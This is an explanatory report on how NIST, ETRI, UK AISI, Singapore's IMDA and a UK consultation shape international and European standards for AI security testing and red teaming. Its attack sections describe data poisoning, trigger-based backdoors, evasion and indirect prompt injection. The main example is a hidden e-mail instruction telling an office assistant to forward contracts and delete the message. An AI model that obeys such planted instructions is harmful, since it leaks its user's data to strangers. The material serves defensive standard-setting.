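# How government-funded research bodies and public consultation shape standards for AI security testing and red teaming

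## What are government-funded research bodies, AI security tests and standards?

A government-funded research body is an organisation that does research mainly with public money, whether or not it is part of the government. Several such bodies study how attackers can make AI systems leak data, misbehave or help cause harm, and they use what they learn to build tests. AI security testing standards are written agreements on how developers and buyers should test an AI system and report the result. After the research and before a standard is agreed, a government body often holds a public consultation, in which it publishes questions or a draft for companies, academics and private citizens to comment on.

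Suppose a company connects a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to an employee's mailbox, calendar and files, and lets it send replies. This office assistant is an AI agent, a system in which an AI model uses software tools to take actions on its own. Anyone can send the employee an e-mail and so put text in front of the model, and much of AI security testing follows from this.

### Who does the research

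The oldest of these bodies are the national measurement institutes. The American institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was founded in 1901 and is a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce. Congress funds it and the department directs it. NIST writes guidelines that anyone may use and standards for the federal government's own computer systems. It cannot issue international standards, so it works on them through outside organisations, which it sometimes funds. For example, NIST awarded $15 million to ASTM International, a private standards body, for a centre that supports American participation in international standards work.

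A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) works closely with a US agency, which funds it and sets its tasks, but its researchers work for an outside organisation rather than the civil service. MITRE, a non-profit company, runs two FFRDCs for the Department of Commerce and NIST, one for cybersecurity. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, part of Johns Hopkins University, has a similar role but is classed as a "university-affiliated research center". The Defense Department pays for most of its work, and the Navy is its main sponsor.

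Neither organisation can issue a standard in its own name, but their staff can help write the government's documents. MITRE employed four of the five people who wrote *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), an early NIST draft on attacks against AI.

South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is a technical institute funded by the government through a yearly contribution and research contracts. A public research council under the science ministry oversees it. ETRI's purpose is to develop technology that Korean industry can use, and its engineers treat standards as part of that job. They propose draft standards to international committees and edit them there, but only the committees can adopt them.

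Government institutes that test AI models are much newer. The British and American governments announced theirs in November 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds and directs it. The American institute is part of NIST and is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, works on guidelines, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Neither institute publishes standards itself. NIST also tasks CAISSI with helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

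The two institutes sometimes work together. In July 2026 they published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured, among other things, whether a model could build a working attack on a known software flaw. This tests whether AI can be used to attack other systems. The office assistant raises the opposite worry, that someone will attack the AI and turn it on its owner. People use "AI security" for both, but a good result on one tells us very little about the other.

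### Why American documents say "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the White House's reason was that the old name suggests tools that merely copy human thinking. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI has the same definition that federal law already gives AI, so the term covers the same technology, and that earlier documents keep their wording.

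The term "superintelligence" can cause confusion. Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that developers typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies still write "AI". Wiley also raised the possibility that federal vocabulary will diverge from existing international standards, which use "AI".

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and adjusted its priorities, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy. The present name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was still recent in late October 2026. Work from before that change carries the name CAISI.

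### How attackers get at an AI system

NIST keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of the system. It leaves out ordinary inaccuracy, such as an assistant misreading a date when nobody has attacked it.

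Some attacks happen before the office installs the assistant. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the data the model learns from. Suppose the developer uses messages that users have marked as safe or suspicious to train the assistant to recognise fraud. An attacker with a few hundred accounts could mark fraudulent invoices as safe, and the assistant would then fail to flag such invoices.

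A backdoor is a narrower form of sabotage and is harder to notice. The model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, then does what the attacker trained it to do. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, said in a public comment that a trigger could be a phrase, a pattern or even invisible code. It pointed out that federal agencies take in large amounts of outside text, such as public submissions and contractors' documents, any of which could contain a trigger. The office assistant might likewise handle ten thousand messages correctly, then read an odd phrase in the next one and send the employee's contacts to a stranger. Ordinary testing would miss this unless a tester happened to type the phrase.

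Other attacks leave the model unchanged and manipulate its input. In an evasion attack, an attacker crafts an input that misleads the model. The best-known cases involve images. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that a vision system took for speed limit signs, and altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. An attacker could similarly swap a few characters in a fraudulent e-mail, or add a few harmless sentences, so that the assistant's model sorts it as genuine.

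In agent hijacking, the attacker goes further and tries to make the assistant act. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message contains, perhaps in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward the last three contracts to an outside address and then delete the message. The model receives the employee's request and the e-mail as one piece of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from those inside a document. The attack succeeds if the model follows the planted instruction. It is also called indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never interacts with the assistant. In direct prompt injection, the person at the keyboard types the malicious prompt, for instance to get a fraudulent letter out of a model trained to refuse. In their index, Vassilev and colleagues list the indirect form under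 three kinds of damage: stopping the system from working, making it do the wrong thing, and getting private information out of it.

That last kind of damage overlaps with data extraction, in which the attacker gets the model to reveal something it should not, such as text memorised in training, the developer's confidential instructions, or the contents of the mailbox. A single e-mail can both hijack the model and extract data, because extraction can be the result of hijacking.

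In November 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition of the catalogue to keep up with changes in the technology (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks against agents and gives these attacks their own index. It is open for comment until 18 December.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it as an adversary would. A red team working on the office assistant would write a malicious e-mail, watch what the assistant did with it, work out why the attack failed, and write a better one.

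A fixed benchmark is a set of prepared questions or tasks that testers put to every model in the same form, with no such loop. One example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale put them to roughly 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time. The best model was right about 67% of the time. A comparable benchmark for the assistant might use 600 e-mails with planted instructions and count how many of those instructions the assistant obeyed.

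Such scores allow comparison across models and years, which a red team's report seldom does. But a benchmark contains only the attacks its makers thought of. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or accidentally, to do well on questions that are already public, so Scale kept the DualChem questions private. A red team can find new attacks, but its result depends on its skill, time and budget. If it finds nothing, the system may be secure or the team may have been weak.

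Both methods often report an attack success rate, which means little unless the reader knows what was counted. A team might, for example, give the assistant 20 tasks and attack each one ten times. If 30 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over 12 tasks, the success rate is 15% when counted by attempt and 60% when counted by task. The second figure is more useful to a company whose attackers can send as many e-mails as they like.

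Penetration testing is older than either. Authorised testers try to break into a computer system through faulty code, careless settings or weak passwords, then list the holes to close. A penetration tester would attack the assistant's mail server, its login page and the stored keys that open the mailbox. A red team could bypass all of these by sending the assistant a message. A programmer can usually close a hole in a server and confirm the fix by repeating the test. Weaknesses in a language model are harder to fix, because the model may resist a malicious e-mail one day and obey the same one the next, and retraining often makes an attack succeed less often without stopping it entirely. A thorough test of an agent needs both approaches, since a real attacker will use whichever is easier.

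All of these belong to testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the full set of checks on a system. For the assistant, testing and evaluation would include running it on ordinary mail and counting its mistakes. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, which might require the assistant to always ask permission before emailing an address outside the company. Validation means checking whether the system suits its purpose. The assistant could pass verification but fail validation if it asked for permission so often that employees clicked "yes" without reading.

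People disagree about how closely AI testing should follow the testing of other software. In *AI Red Teaming*, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency argued that AI is a type of software and that evaluators should build on four decades of software TEVV instead of starting again. They cited the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s, as evidence that software safety risks are not new. That seems right, but they are less convincing when they suggest that AI's unpredictability is not special either because no general method can prove the interesting properties of every program. Engineers can still prove a good deal about particular programs, and nobody can yet do the same for how a large language model will treat every possible e-mail. This is a large part of why AI testing relies so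 heavily on red teaming.

Spring and Bawa also define AI red teaming as "third-party" evaluation of safety and security. Unlike the usual definition, theirs excludes a developer's own red team and includes outside evaluations that involve no attack.

### From a finding to a law

If researchers show that planted instructions hijack an AI assistant in a third of the tasks they tried, that is a research finding. It does not require anyone to act, and other researchers can repeat the work and disagree.

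A guideline is advice from a body with some standing. For example, NIST might recommend that companies repeat hijacking tests whenever they change the model behind an assistant. NIST usually publishes a draft and invites comments first, but its staff decide which comments to accept. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guideline for measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities. Vassilev and colleagues state in their catalogue that NIST's guidance is voluntary and lacks the force of law. They decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate, since that depends on the use.

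A standard needs agreement from people outside the organisation that drafted it. Members of standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the European body ETSI approve the texts, though not necessarily unanimously. ISO seeks general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance, then puts a full International Standard to a vote of its national members. A standard can contain requirements, worded with "shall" where a guideline would use "should", so that an auditor can check whether a company meets them.

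A technical specification (TS) comes from the same bodies but has less agreement or maturity behind it. An ISO committee can publish one by a two-thirds vote of its own members when a subject is still developing or wider agreement is not yet possible. At ETSI, a technical committee can approve a TS by itself, whereas a European Standard goes to the national standards organisations for a vote. This suits an unsettled field like agent security, because a specification on testing e-mail assistants can appear while the attacks it describes are still current. A buyer who sees "ISO" or "ETSI" on the cover may not realise that a much smaller group approved the document than would approve a full standard.

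Standards and technical specifications are voluntary, but a law can make a standard binding by referring to it.

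## How does a research institute's proposal become an international standard?

In August 2025 ETRI announced that it had proposed an international standard for red teaming AI systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. The document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, *Testing of AI — Part 7: Red teaming*, is still in preparation, and ETRI hopes it will be published in December 2027. Until then, a committee in which ETRI has no vote controls the draft.

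That committee is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee through which ISO and IEC write standards for information technology. Its members are countries, each of which has one vote and takes part through a national body, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 countries as participating members, which must vote, and 26 as observers, which may comment and attend meetings. More than 800 experts work on the committee's documents. About 250 people attend a typical full meeting, half of them online.

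Outside organisations can join as "liaisons". They can comment, and some can send experts to help with the drafting, but they cannot vote.

### Getting a project approved

Under the procedures that apply to all ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026), a proposal for a new project can come from a national body, another committee, the committee's own secretariat, the management of ISO or IEC, or an outside organisation with category A liaison, the closest kind. Research institutes are not on this list, so ETRI's engineers have to persuade someone who is, most obviously South Korea's national body, the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards.

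Ideas for standards in SC 42 also come from its working groups of experts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record one working group's recommendation, made at the Versailles meeting, for a standard on the quality of data that generative AI produces. The group had already filled in the proposal form, written an outline and found an editor. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and four more countries abstained. The committee launched the ballot anyway, so objections from several influential countries do not necessarily stop a proposal at this stage. A year later, the committee's business plan listed the subject among its new areas of work.

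The ballot normally lasts 12 weeks, and only participating members vote. Two-thirds of the votes must be in favour, and at least five of the countries in favour must each promise an expert to work on the text. This second condition keeps the committee from approving work that nobody intends to do. Abstentions and votes against without a written reason do not count. A proposal would need 33 votes in favour if all 49 members of SC 42 voted yes or no, but only 20 if 19 of them abstained.

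The Versailles meeting also created the 42119 series on testing AI. At first the series had two parts, an overview and a document on verification and validation, and neither was about red teaming. ISO/IEC (2025) registered the red-teaming project on 15 April 2025, so the countries probably voted on it in the six months between the meeting and that date.

The organization that proposes a standard can influence its text from the start. It must supply a first draft or at least an outline, and it nominates the project leader. The committee appoints the leader but must take the nomination into account. According to ETRI, the editor of the red-teaming document is Jeon Jong Hong, one of its principal researchers.

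### Writing the text

ISO/IEC gave the project to Joint Working Group 2, which SC 42 shares with SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee (ISO/IEC, 2025). Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom is the group's convenor for 2025 to 2027. Another subcommittee, SC 27, is mainly responsible for security standards, and SC 42 keeps in close contact with it. The red teaming project therefore went to specialists in software testing, and the document's scope reflects this.

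Participating countries and category A liaisons choose the experts in the group, but the experts speak for themselves and do not have to defend a national position. Category C liaisons, which join a single working group, send representatives who speak for their organisation. An outsider with useful knowledge can attend two meetings as the convenor's guest, but then needs a national body or a liaison organisation as a sponsor.

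The group works on the working draft until it reaches consensus, without a vote. The editor must follow the group's instructions and set aside any national loyalty, so Jeon cannot simply write ETRI's methods into the text. Still, whoever writes the first version of a paragraph usually has a lot of influence over the final version, because everyone else has to argue for a change.

ETRI has also organised support in South Korea. It formed a consortium with Naver, KT, LG AI Research and other Korean companies for international work on red teaming, and it is working with Asan Medical Center in Seoul to develop a red-teaming method for healthcare. Asia Business Daily reported that ETRI wants the standard's procedures to work in healthcare, finance and defence.

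Jeon proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the overview of AI testing, and edited it with Stuart Reid, the technical director of STA Testing Consulting. Reid is a well-known specialist in software testing, but ETRI also describes STA as one of its own start-up companies, so both editors had a connection to the same institute. The work took more than five years. The money came from two successive projects on testing AI in medical devices, although the document covers AI systems of every kind. Both projects were part of a research programme that South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety supported.

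### Comments and votes

Once the working group has agreed on a draft, the committee can circulate it for comment. Participating members and observers get at least eight weeks to reply. Category A liaisons can comment too, and the committee must treat their comments like a country's. The committee must respond to every comment.

The committee's chair then judges whether there is consensus. Opposition counts as "sustained" only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and the chair and the committee's staff decide what that means. They must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but if they fail, they can record the objection and continue. The objector can appeal.

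The next steps depend on the type of document. The red-teaming text is a technical specification, which needs fewer votes than a full International Standard.

| Stage | Technical specification | International Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the project | Participating members vote, normally for 12 weeks | The same |
| Comments on a committee draft | Optional | Usual, but the chair can skip the stage |
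| Enquiry vote | None | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks |
| Final vote | Participating members vote for 8 weeks | All national bodies vote for 6 weeks, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes |
| Votes needed to publish | Two-thirds of participating members voting | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |

Every national body in ISO or IEC can vote on a full standard, even if it never joined SC 42. On the red-teaming specification, the committee's 26 observers can comment but not vote, and countries outside the committee have no formal say. The procedures also allow competing technical specifications on the same subject, so others could be published alongside ETRI's text as long as they do not contradict an existing International Standard.

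Voting takes up little of the total time. ISO/IEC (2025) released the final draft of its overview of AI testing on 26 May 2025, began preparing it for publication on 5 August and published it on 3 November. These last steps took just over five months, after years of drafting and negotiation.

The red-teaming project has a stricter timetable. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months of entering the work programme, in this case by April 2028. They can extend the limit by up to a year for an International Standard, but the procedures provide no such extension for a technical specification. ETRI's target of December 2027 leaves about four months to spare. The public project pages still list the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, and show no committee draft or final ballot.

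### From testing models to testing systems

ETRI presents the overview, TS 42119-2, as the first standard to define test methods for the whole life of an AI system. It refers to tests at several stages. Before training, testers check whether the data is accurate, complete and representative. They then test the trained model by itself to see whether it performs acceptably in the setting where people will use it. Once the system is in use, they watch for "drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions become less like the training data. For instance, an office assistant that learned to recognise fraudulent invoices from last year's examples may miss newer kinds of fraud.

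This broader approach is sensible because many failures do not come from the model alone. For example, testing a model by itself could not show that it might be harmless in an assistant that can only summarise e-mail but dangerous in one that can also forward contracts.

ETRI's definitions of adversarial testing and red teaming reflect the same change. Adversarial testing means trying evasion attacks on a model, whereas red teaming means probing a whole system for harmful or biased results as well as security holes. The overview covers adversarial testing and leaves red teaming to part 7.

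However, ETRI goes too far when it suggests that the overview supplies the verification and certification standards that South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU's AI Act require for high-risk systems. According to its published scope (ISO/IEC, 2025), the document explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series of software testing standards, to AI and how to choose tests based on a system's risks. Certifiers could find this guidance useful, but it is not a certification scheme.

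### How red teaming fits into software testing

The 29119 series is meant for any organisation that tests any kind of software. It describes testing at three levels. At the organisational level, a company sets its general testing policy. At the management level, someone plans and supervises the tests for a particular project. At the "dynamic" level, testers run the software and record what happens. Other parts of the series cover techniques for designing tests and templates for reporting them.

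The official scope of the red-teaming specification covers terminology, the choice of risks, objectives and routes of attack, methods for planning and carrying out the exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings. It also includes guidance on where red teaming belongs in a system's life cycle. The methods are to align with the 29119 processes "as appropriate", which gives the working group considerable freedom to decide how closely to follow them.

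For the office assistant, the organisational policy might require a red team to attack every new version before employees get it. The plan would set out which attacks matter most, such as planted instructions in e-mails, and how many people would work on them for how long. At the dynamic level, the testers would write and send malicious e-mails and record each attempt.

Red teaming does not fit the 29119 processes perfectly. In much ordinary software testing, the tester writes down the correct result in advance and checks whether the program produces it. A red team often does not know what it is looking for until it finds it, and each attack depends on how the last one went. However, the 29119 processes allow unscripted testing, so the working group does not have to turn red teaming into a list of prepared cases.

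A standard report is probably the most valuable thing red teaming could borrow from software testing. Listing the attacks tried, the hours spent and the testers' access would make it much easier to judge a red team that found nothing.

The specification will have limits even if everything goes well. Its scope covers "guidance", procedures and recommendations, while the overview's scope also includes requirements. If the final text keeps to this, an auditor will find little in it that a company must do. The specification is also meant to be "technology-agnostic" and apply to all types of AI system. That is reasonable for a document that takes almost three years to write, since a list of current attacks would be out of date before it was published. NIST's attack catalogue needed a new draft after only 20 months. But the office's red team won't learn which e-mails to write from general advice,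 so testers will still need a catalogue like NIST's alongside the specification.

### Singapore's proposal

Another document in the series, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, came from Singapore. SC 42 discussed it there on 20–24 April 2026, at a meeting organised by two government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Enterprise Singapore. The trade publication SmartCitiesWorld described it as a new international standard for testing generative AI, focused on benchmarking and red teaming, "where ethical hackers simulate cyberattacks".

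The official documents describe a narrower project, which ISO/IEC registered as *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*. It covers systems that take in text and produce text, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents or write code, but not image generators. The office assistant would be partly covered because its summaries are text, but the scope does not mention systems that take actions, such as forwarding a file.

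Press descriptions of red teaming are even less accurate. The ISO/IEC proposal that BSI put before the British public limits the term to safety testing with prompts, as distinct from wider cybersecurity testing. It expressly excludes data poisoning and model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training data from a model's answers. A company could follow the finished document carefully and still not know whether someone had tampered with its training data.

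SmartCitiesWorld was right that benchmarking matters to the project, although the short official scope does not use the word. The longer proposal treats benchmarks and red teaming as complementary and includes plans to explain the strengths and limits of each. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks and so has an interest in the project, summarises it as "Defining Good Benchmarks". SC 42 approved MLCommons as a category A liaison in October 2024, which allows it to nominate experts to the working groups. MLCommons reports that it is contributing to part 8 and that part 3 of the series already cites its benchmarks as examples.

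The case for the project is that companies now assess generative AI in many different ways and cannot compare their results. A shared method should make assessments consistent and easier to reproduce. Yet the proposal rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. One developer could try 50 prompts and another 50,000, and both might comply. A good reason for this flexibility is that a suitable number for a recipe chatbot would be far too low for a medical one. But the results will be comparable only if the document requires testers to report how many prompts they used, how they chose them and what they counted as a failure.

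Engineers at South Korea's ETRI edit the text themselves, whereas Singapore's IMDA is a government agency that had already built testing tools for domestic use, including the AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing language model applications. Part 8 builds on that work. The proposal also draws on what government AI institutes have done. It mentions joint tests by their international network in November 2024 and February 2025, a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute, and two testing tools, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI).

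Part 8 is also registered at stage 20.00 and is meant to build on part 7. If the red-teaming text changes or runs late, Singapore's project may have to change or wait too. The project's number is also recent, since the September 2025 business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 still listed part 8 as a future document on testing systems that continue to learn, more than five years away.

### NIST's zero drafts

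The United States is trying another way to bring proposals into the same system. NIST gathers public views on a topic, writes a thorough first text called a "zero draft", collects comments on it, and submits the revised text to a standards body as a proposal. NIST published an outline for a zero draft on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) in July 2025 and a draft on AI documentation in July 2026.

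The procedures require only an outline to start a project in SC 42. A zero draft is meant to provide much more, so that the working group can begin by correcting a text instead of writing one from scratch.

A zero draft could save a lot of time, because most of the time goes into drafting. The red-teaming project has 32 months between its registration and its target date, and the compulsory final vote takes only two of them. But NIST would still have to go through all of the committee's steps. It is not a national body, so in SC 42 it would normally work through ANSI. The participating countries would still have to approve the project, and their experts could rewrite the text as much as they liked. If they disagreed with NIST's approach, the draft might save no time. Preparing the draft before submission also takes time, which ISO's count does not include.

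NIST's process is clearly more open than that of ISO and IEC. Anyone, in any country, can read NIST's drafts and send comments without joining anything. ISO and IEC circulate working drafts within the working group and committee drafts among members and liaisons. Members of the public have to go through a national body, and opportunities to comment vary from one body to another. BSI, for example, put Singapore's proposal on its website with a comment form. Such comments help BSI decide its position, but BSI itself speaks and votes in the committee. Experts who want to take part directly need a sponsor, and an employer or funder who will pay for their time. ETSI, the European standards body, has its own membership and voting rules.

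NIST decides what goes into a zero draft but can lose its influence over the text as soon as it hands the draft over. ETRI had to win the committee's approval early, with much less on paper, but its researcher can remain editor until publication. For an institute that wants to shape the final wording, the editor's position is probably more useful than a finished first draft. NIST could try to have both by asking ANSI to nominate a NIST staff member as project leader.

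People who comment on a zero draft have no such option. The committee must answer comments from its members and liaisons, but it doesn't have to reply to someone who wrote to NIST a year earlier. If the working group deletes a paragraph that a small company persuaded NIST to include, the company may not find out until the standard goes on sale.

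## How did a British government consultation become a European standard?

In May 2024 the UK government published a draft code of practice on AI security and invited comments from anywhere in the world. ETSI adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. This took 19 months, much less than the ISO and IEC red-teaming specification will probably need. Public comments led to considerable changes in the testing provisions before the text reached ETSI, which kept the revised provisions word for word.

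### The research behind the draft

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs UK AISI, wrote the draft. The department started from guidelines on secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published in November 2023 with its American counterpart and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries had endorsed the guidelines.

The department also commissioned several studies, whose main findings appear in an annex to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Queen's University Belfast analysed 415 sources on the subject and found that industry had produced only 28% of them. Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, found 45 different recommendations for reducing the risks. A separate risk assessment found weaknesses at every stage of an AI system's life. Most of the 22 attacks it listed were demonstrations,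 and only a few had happened in real life.

IFF Research surveyed 350 British businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% did not know.

These findings are good evidence that businesses needed guidance. They are much less useful for deciding what guidance to give about testing, because none of them compares one testing method with another.

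### Who replied and what they supported

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024. Its two main proposals were that the government publish a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. The government chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI is a non-profit association in France rather than an EU body, so Britain could still work through it after leaving the EU.

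The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the individuals, 44% worked in cyber security or IT and 20% were academics. Of the 72 organisations that said where they were headquartered, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% in the rest of Europe. That 7% is about five organisations, very few for a text that became a European Standard, although some trade associations also had members in other countries.

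| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should there be a voluntary code, followed by a global standard? | 80% | 11% | 9% | 116 |
| Does the code assign duties to the right groups? | 62% | 29% | 8% | 109 |
| Does the code give enough detail? | 45% | 32% | 23% | 107 |
| Should the code include the principle on testing? | 88% | 7% | 6% | 104 |
| Is the government's analysis of the alternatives right? | 64% | 20% | 15% | 98 |

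Support for the code's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Many people who supported the testing principle still wanted to rewrite it, and 50 of its supporters left comments.

The overall figure of 80% also hides some disagreement. Of the few opponents who gave reasons, some thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once. The percentages count responses, so an association that spoke for many companies seems to have counted the same as one person. techUK (2024), an association of British technology companies, reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

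In the consultation, 45% of respondents said the code was detailed enough, though the government claimed that "a majority" did. The most common request, even from those who had said yes, was for more detail. The government kept the code short and hired the company Kainos to write a separate implementation guide.

### How red teaming dropped out

The draft recommended "red teaming or other adversarial testing". HackerOne's *The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the company's submission, which stressed the importance of AI red teaming and independent testers. HackerOne sells security testing, so it had a commercial interest in both. Other respondents thought the draft's testing provisions were too detailed, especially as there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The government agreed with them and removed the recommendation.

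The response does not name the people who objected. techUK had argued that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations instead of prescriptive requirements, which fits the complaint, but nothing published links its submission to this change. It is also unclear how many people objected. The government lists changes to the red-teaming provision as a "frequently cited" theme, a label it used for points raised by at least 15% of respondents to a question. If it counted only those who left comments on testing, eight or nine people would have been enough, and some of them may have wanted a stronger provision.

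The government was right that no international framework existed, and the ISO and IEC specification is still unfinished. But this was not a very good reason for the change, because the draft only recommended red teaming and allowed other kinds of adversarial testing instead. No company would have had to follow a method that nobody had agreed on.

The government also made some provisions stricter in response to the comments. It added a requirement to repeat evaluations on released models before using them. It turned one recommendation into a requirement for developers to publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a customer check that nobody has altered a model. It also added a thirteenth principle on the safe disposal of data and models.

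### The testing provisions side by side

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do. Because it is voluntary, its requirements matter only to companies that want to claim they follow it. The Code defines "developers" as those who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators" as those who put it to use. A company that buys an office assistant and connects it to its employees' mailboxes would be a system operator.

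| Subject | Draft code, May 2024 | Final Code, January 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers **shall** make sure everything they release has had security testing (9.1) | Essentially the same (9.1) | Same as final Code (5.2.5-1) | Same (5.2.5-1) |
| Testing by the system operator | Developers **shall** work closely with operators on testing after deployment (9.2.1) | Operators **shall** test before deployment, with developers' support (9.2) | Same as final Code (5.2.5-2) | Same (5.2.5-2) |
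| Red teaming | Evaluations **should** include red teaming or other adversarial testing (9.2.2) | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Independent testers | Testers **should** be skilled and, where possible, independent and external (9.2.3) | Developers and operators **should** use independent security testers with relevant skills (9.2.1) | Same as final Code (5.2.5-2.1) | Same (5.2.5-2.1) |
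| Testing after a major update | Developers **should** test again as if the system were new (11.3) | Developers **should** repeat security testing as if the system were new (11.2) | Same as final Code (5.4.1-2) | Same (5.4.1-2) |
| Repeating evaluations on a released model | No provision | Developers and operators **shall** do this for models they intend to use (7.3) | Same as final Code (5.2.3-3) | Same (5.2.3-3) |

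The biggest gain is the operator's duty to test before deployment. A developer cannot know which mailboxes, files and tools each customer will connect to a model, so the operator is often the only one who can test the whole system. The government described this as a duty to do security testing, but the provision itself refers only to "testing", so a company could argue that it had complied by checking that its assistant summarised e-mails accurately.

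The requirements for testing after changes are also weaker than they first appear. The office must repeat the evaluations if it switches to a newly released model, but if the developer makes a major update to its own system, new security testing is only recommended. That separate recommendation would be pointless if every update counted as a release and so needed testing anyway. Oddly, companies must reconsider the threats to a system whenever they change a setting, which is often a much smaller change.

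### From the Code to a European Standard

ETSI's Securing Artificial Intelligence committee was responsible for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, technical specification TS 104 223, which appeared in April 2025, less than three months after the Code. ETSI had evidently begun work earlier, because the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* already mentioned the specification by number.

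The committee then put the text forward as a full European Standard. The approval procedure, in which national standards organisations vote, ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. The standard has the same title as the specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and contains 72 provisions under 13 principles. Only six of these provisions come under the testing principle, and two of those six are requirements.

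ETSI's version history gives dates but no comments, so it does not show whether any national organisations asked for changes to the testing provisions. If they did, the changes were not made. The British origin of the European Standard is still visible in places. For example, its definition of "end-users" refers to a group created by "the voluntary Code", which the standard does not otherwise introduce.

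One change did affect how companies can use the text. The technical specification listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it, including a superseded NIST draft and guides from Google, Cisco and Amazon. The European Standard makes them all optional. This is sensible, since an auditor could hardly check a company against general guidance. However, NIST's catalogue of attacks is now only suggested reading. The standard also cites the catalogue's 2023 edition, although NIST had published a newer one nine months before the standard.

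National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any national standards that conflicted with it. These deadlines do not apply to companies. EVS (2025), the Estonian organisation, made its version valid from 31 December 2025.

### What the standard leaves open

The standard requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their own systems, and recommends that they consider attacks such as data poisoning and model inversion. It does not specify which attacks a company must try. The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, the main danger to the office assistant, but no provision requires anyone to test for it.

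The provision closest to agent hijacking recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". It does not quite fit, because a stranger who sends a malicious e-mail is neither an operator nor an end-user. A broader provision requires companies to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This would cover the e-mail, but it does not specify how well a system must withstand such attacks.

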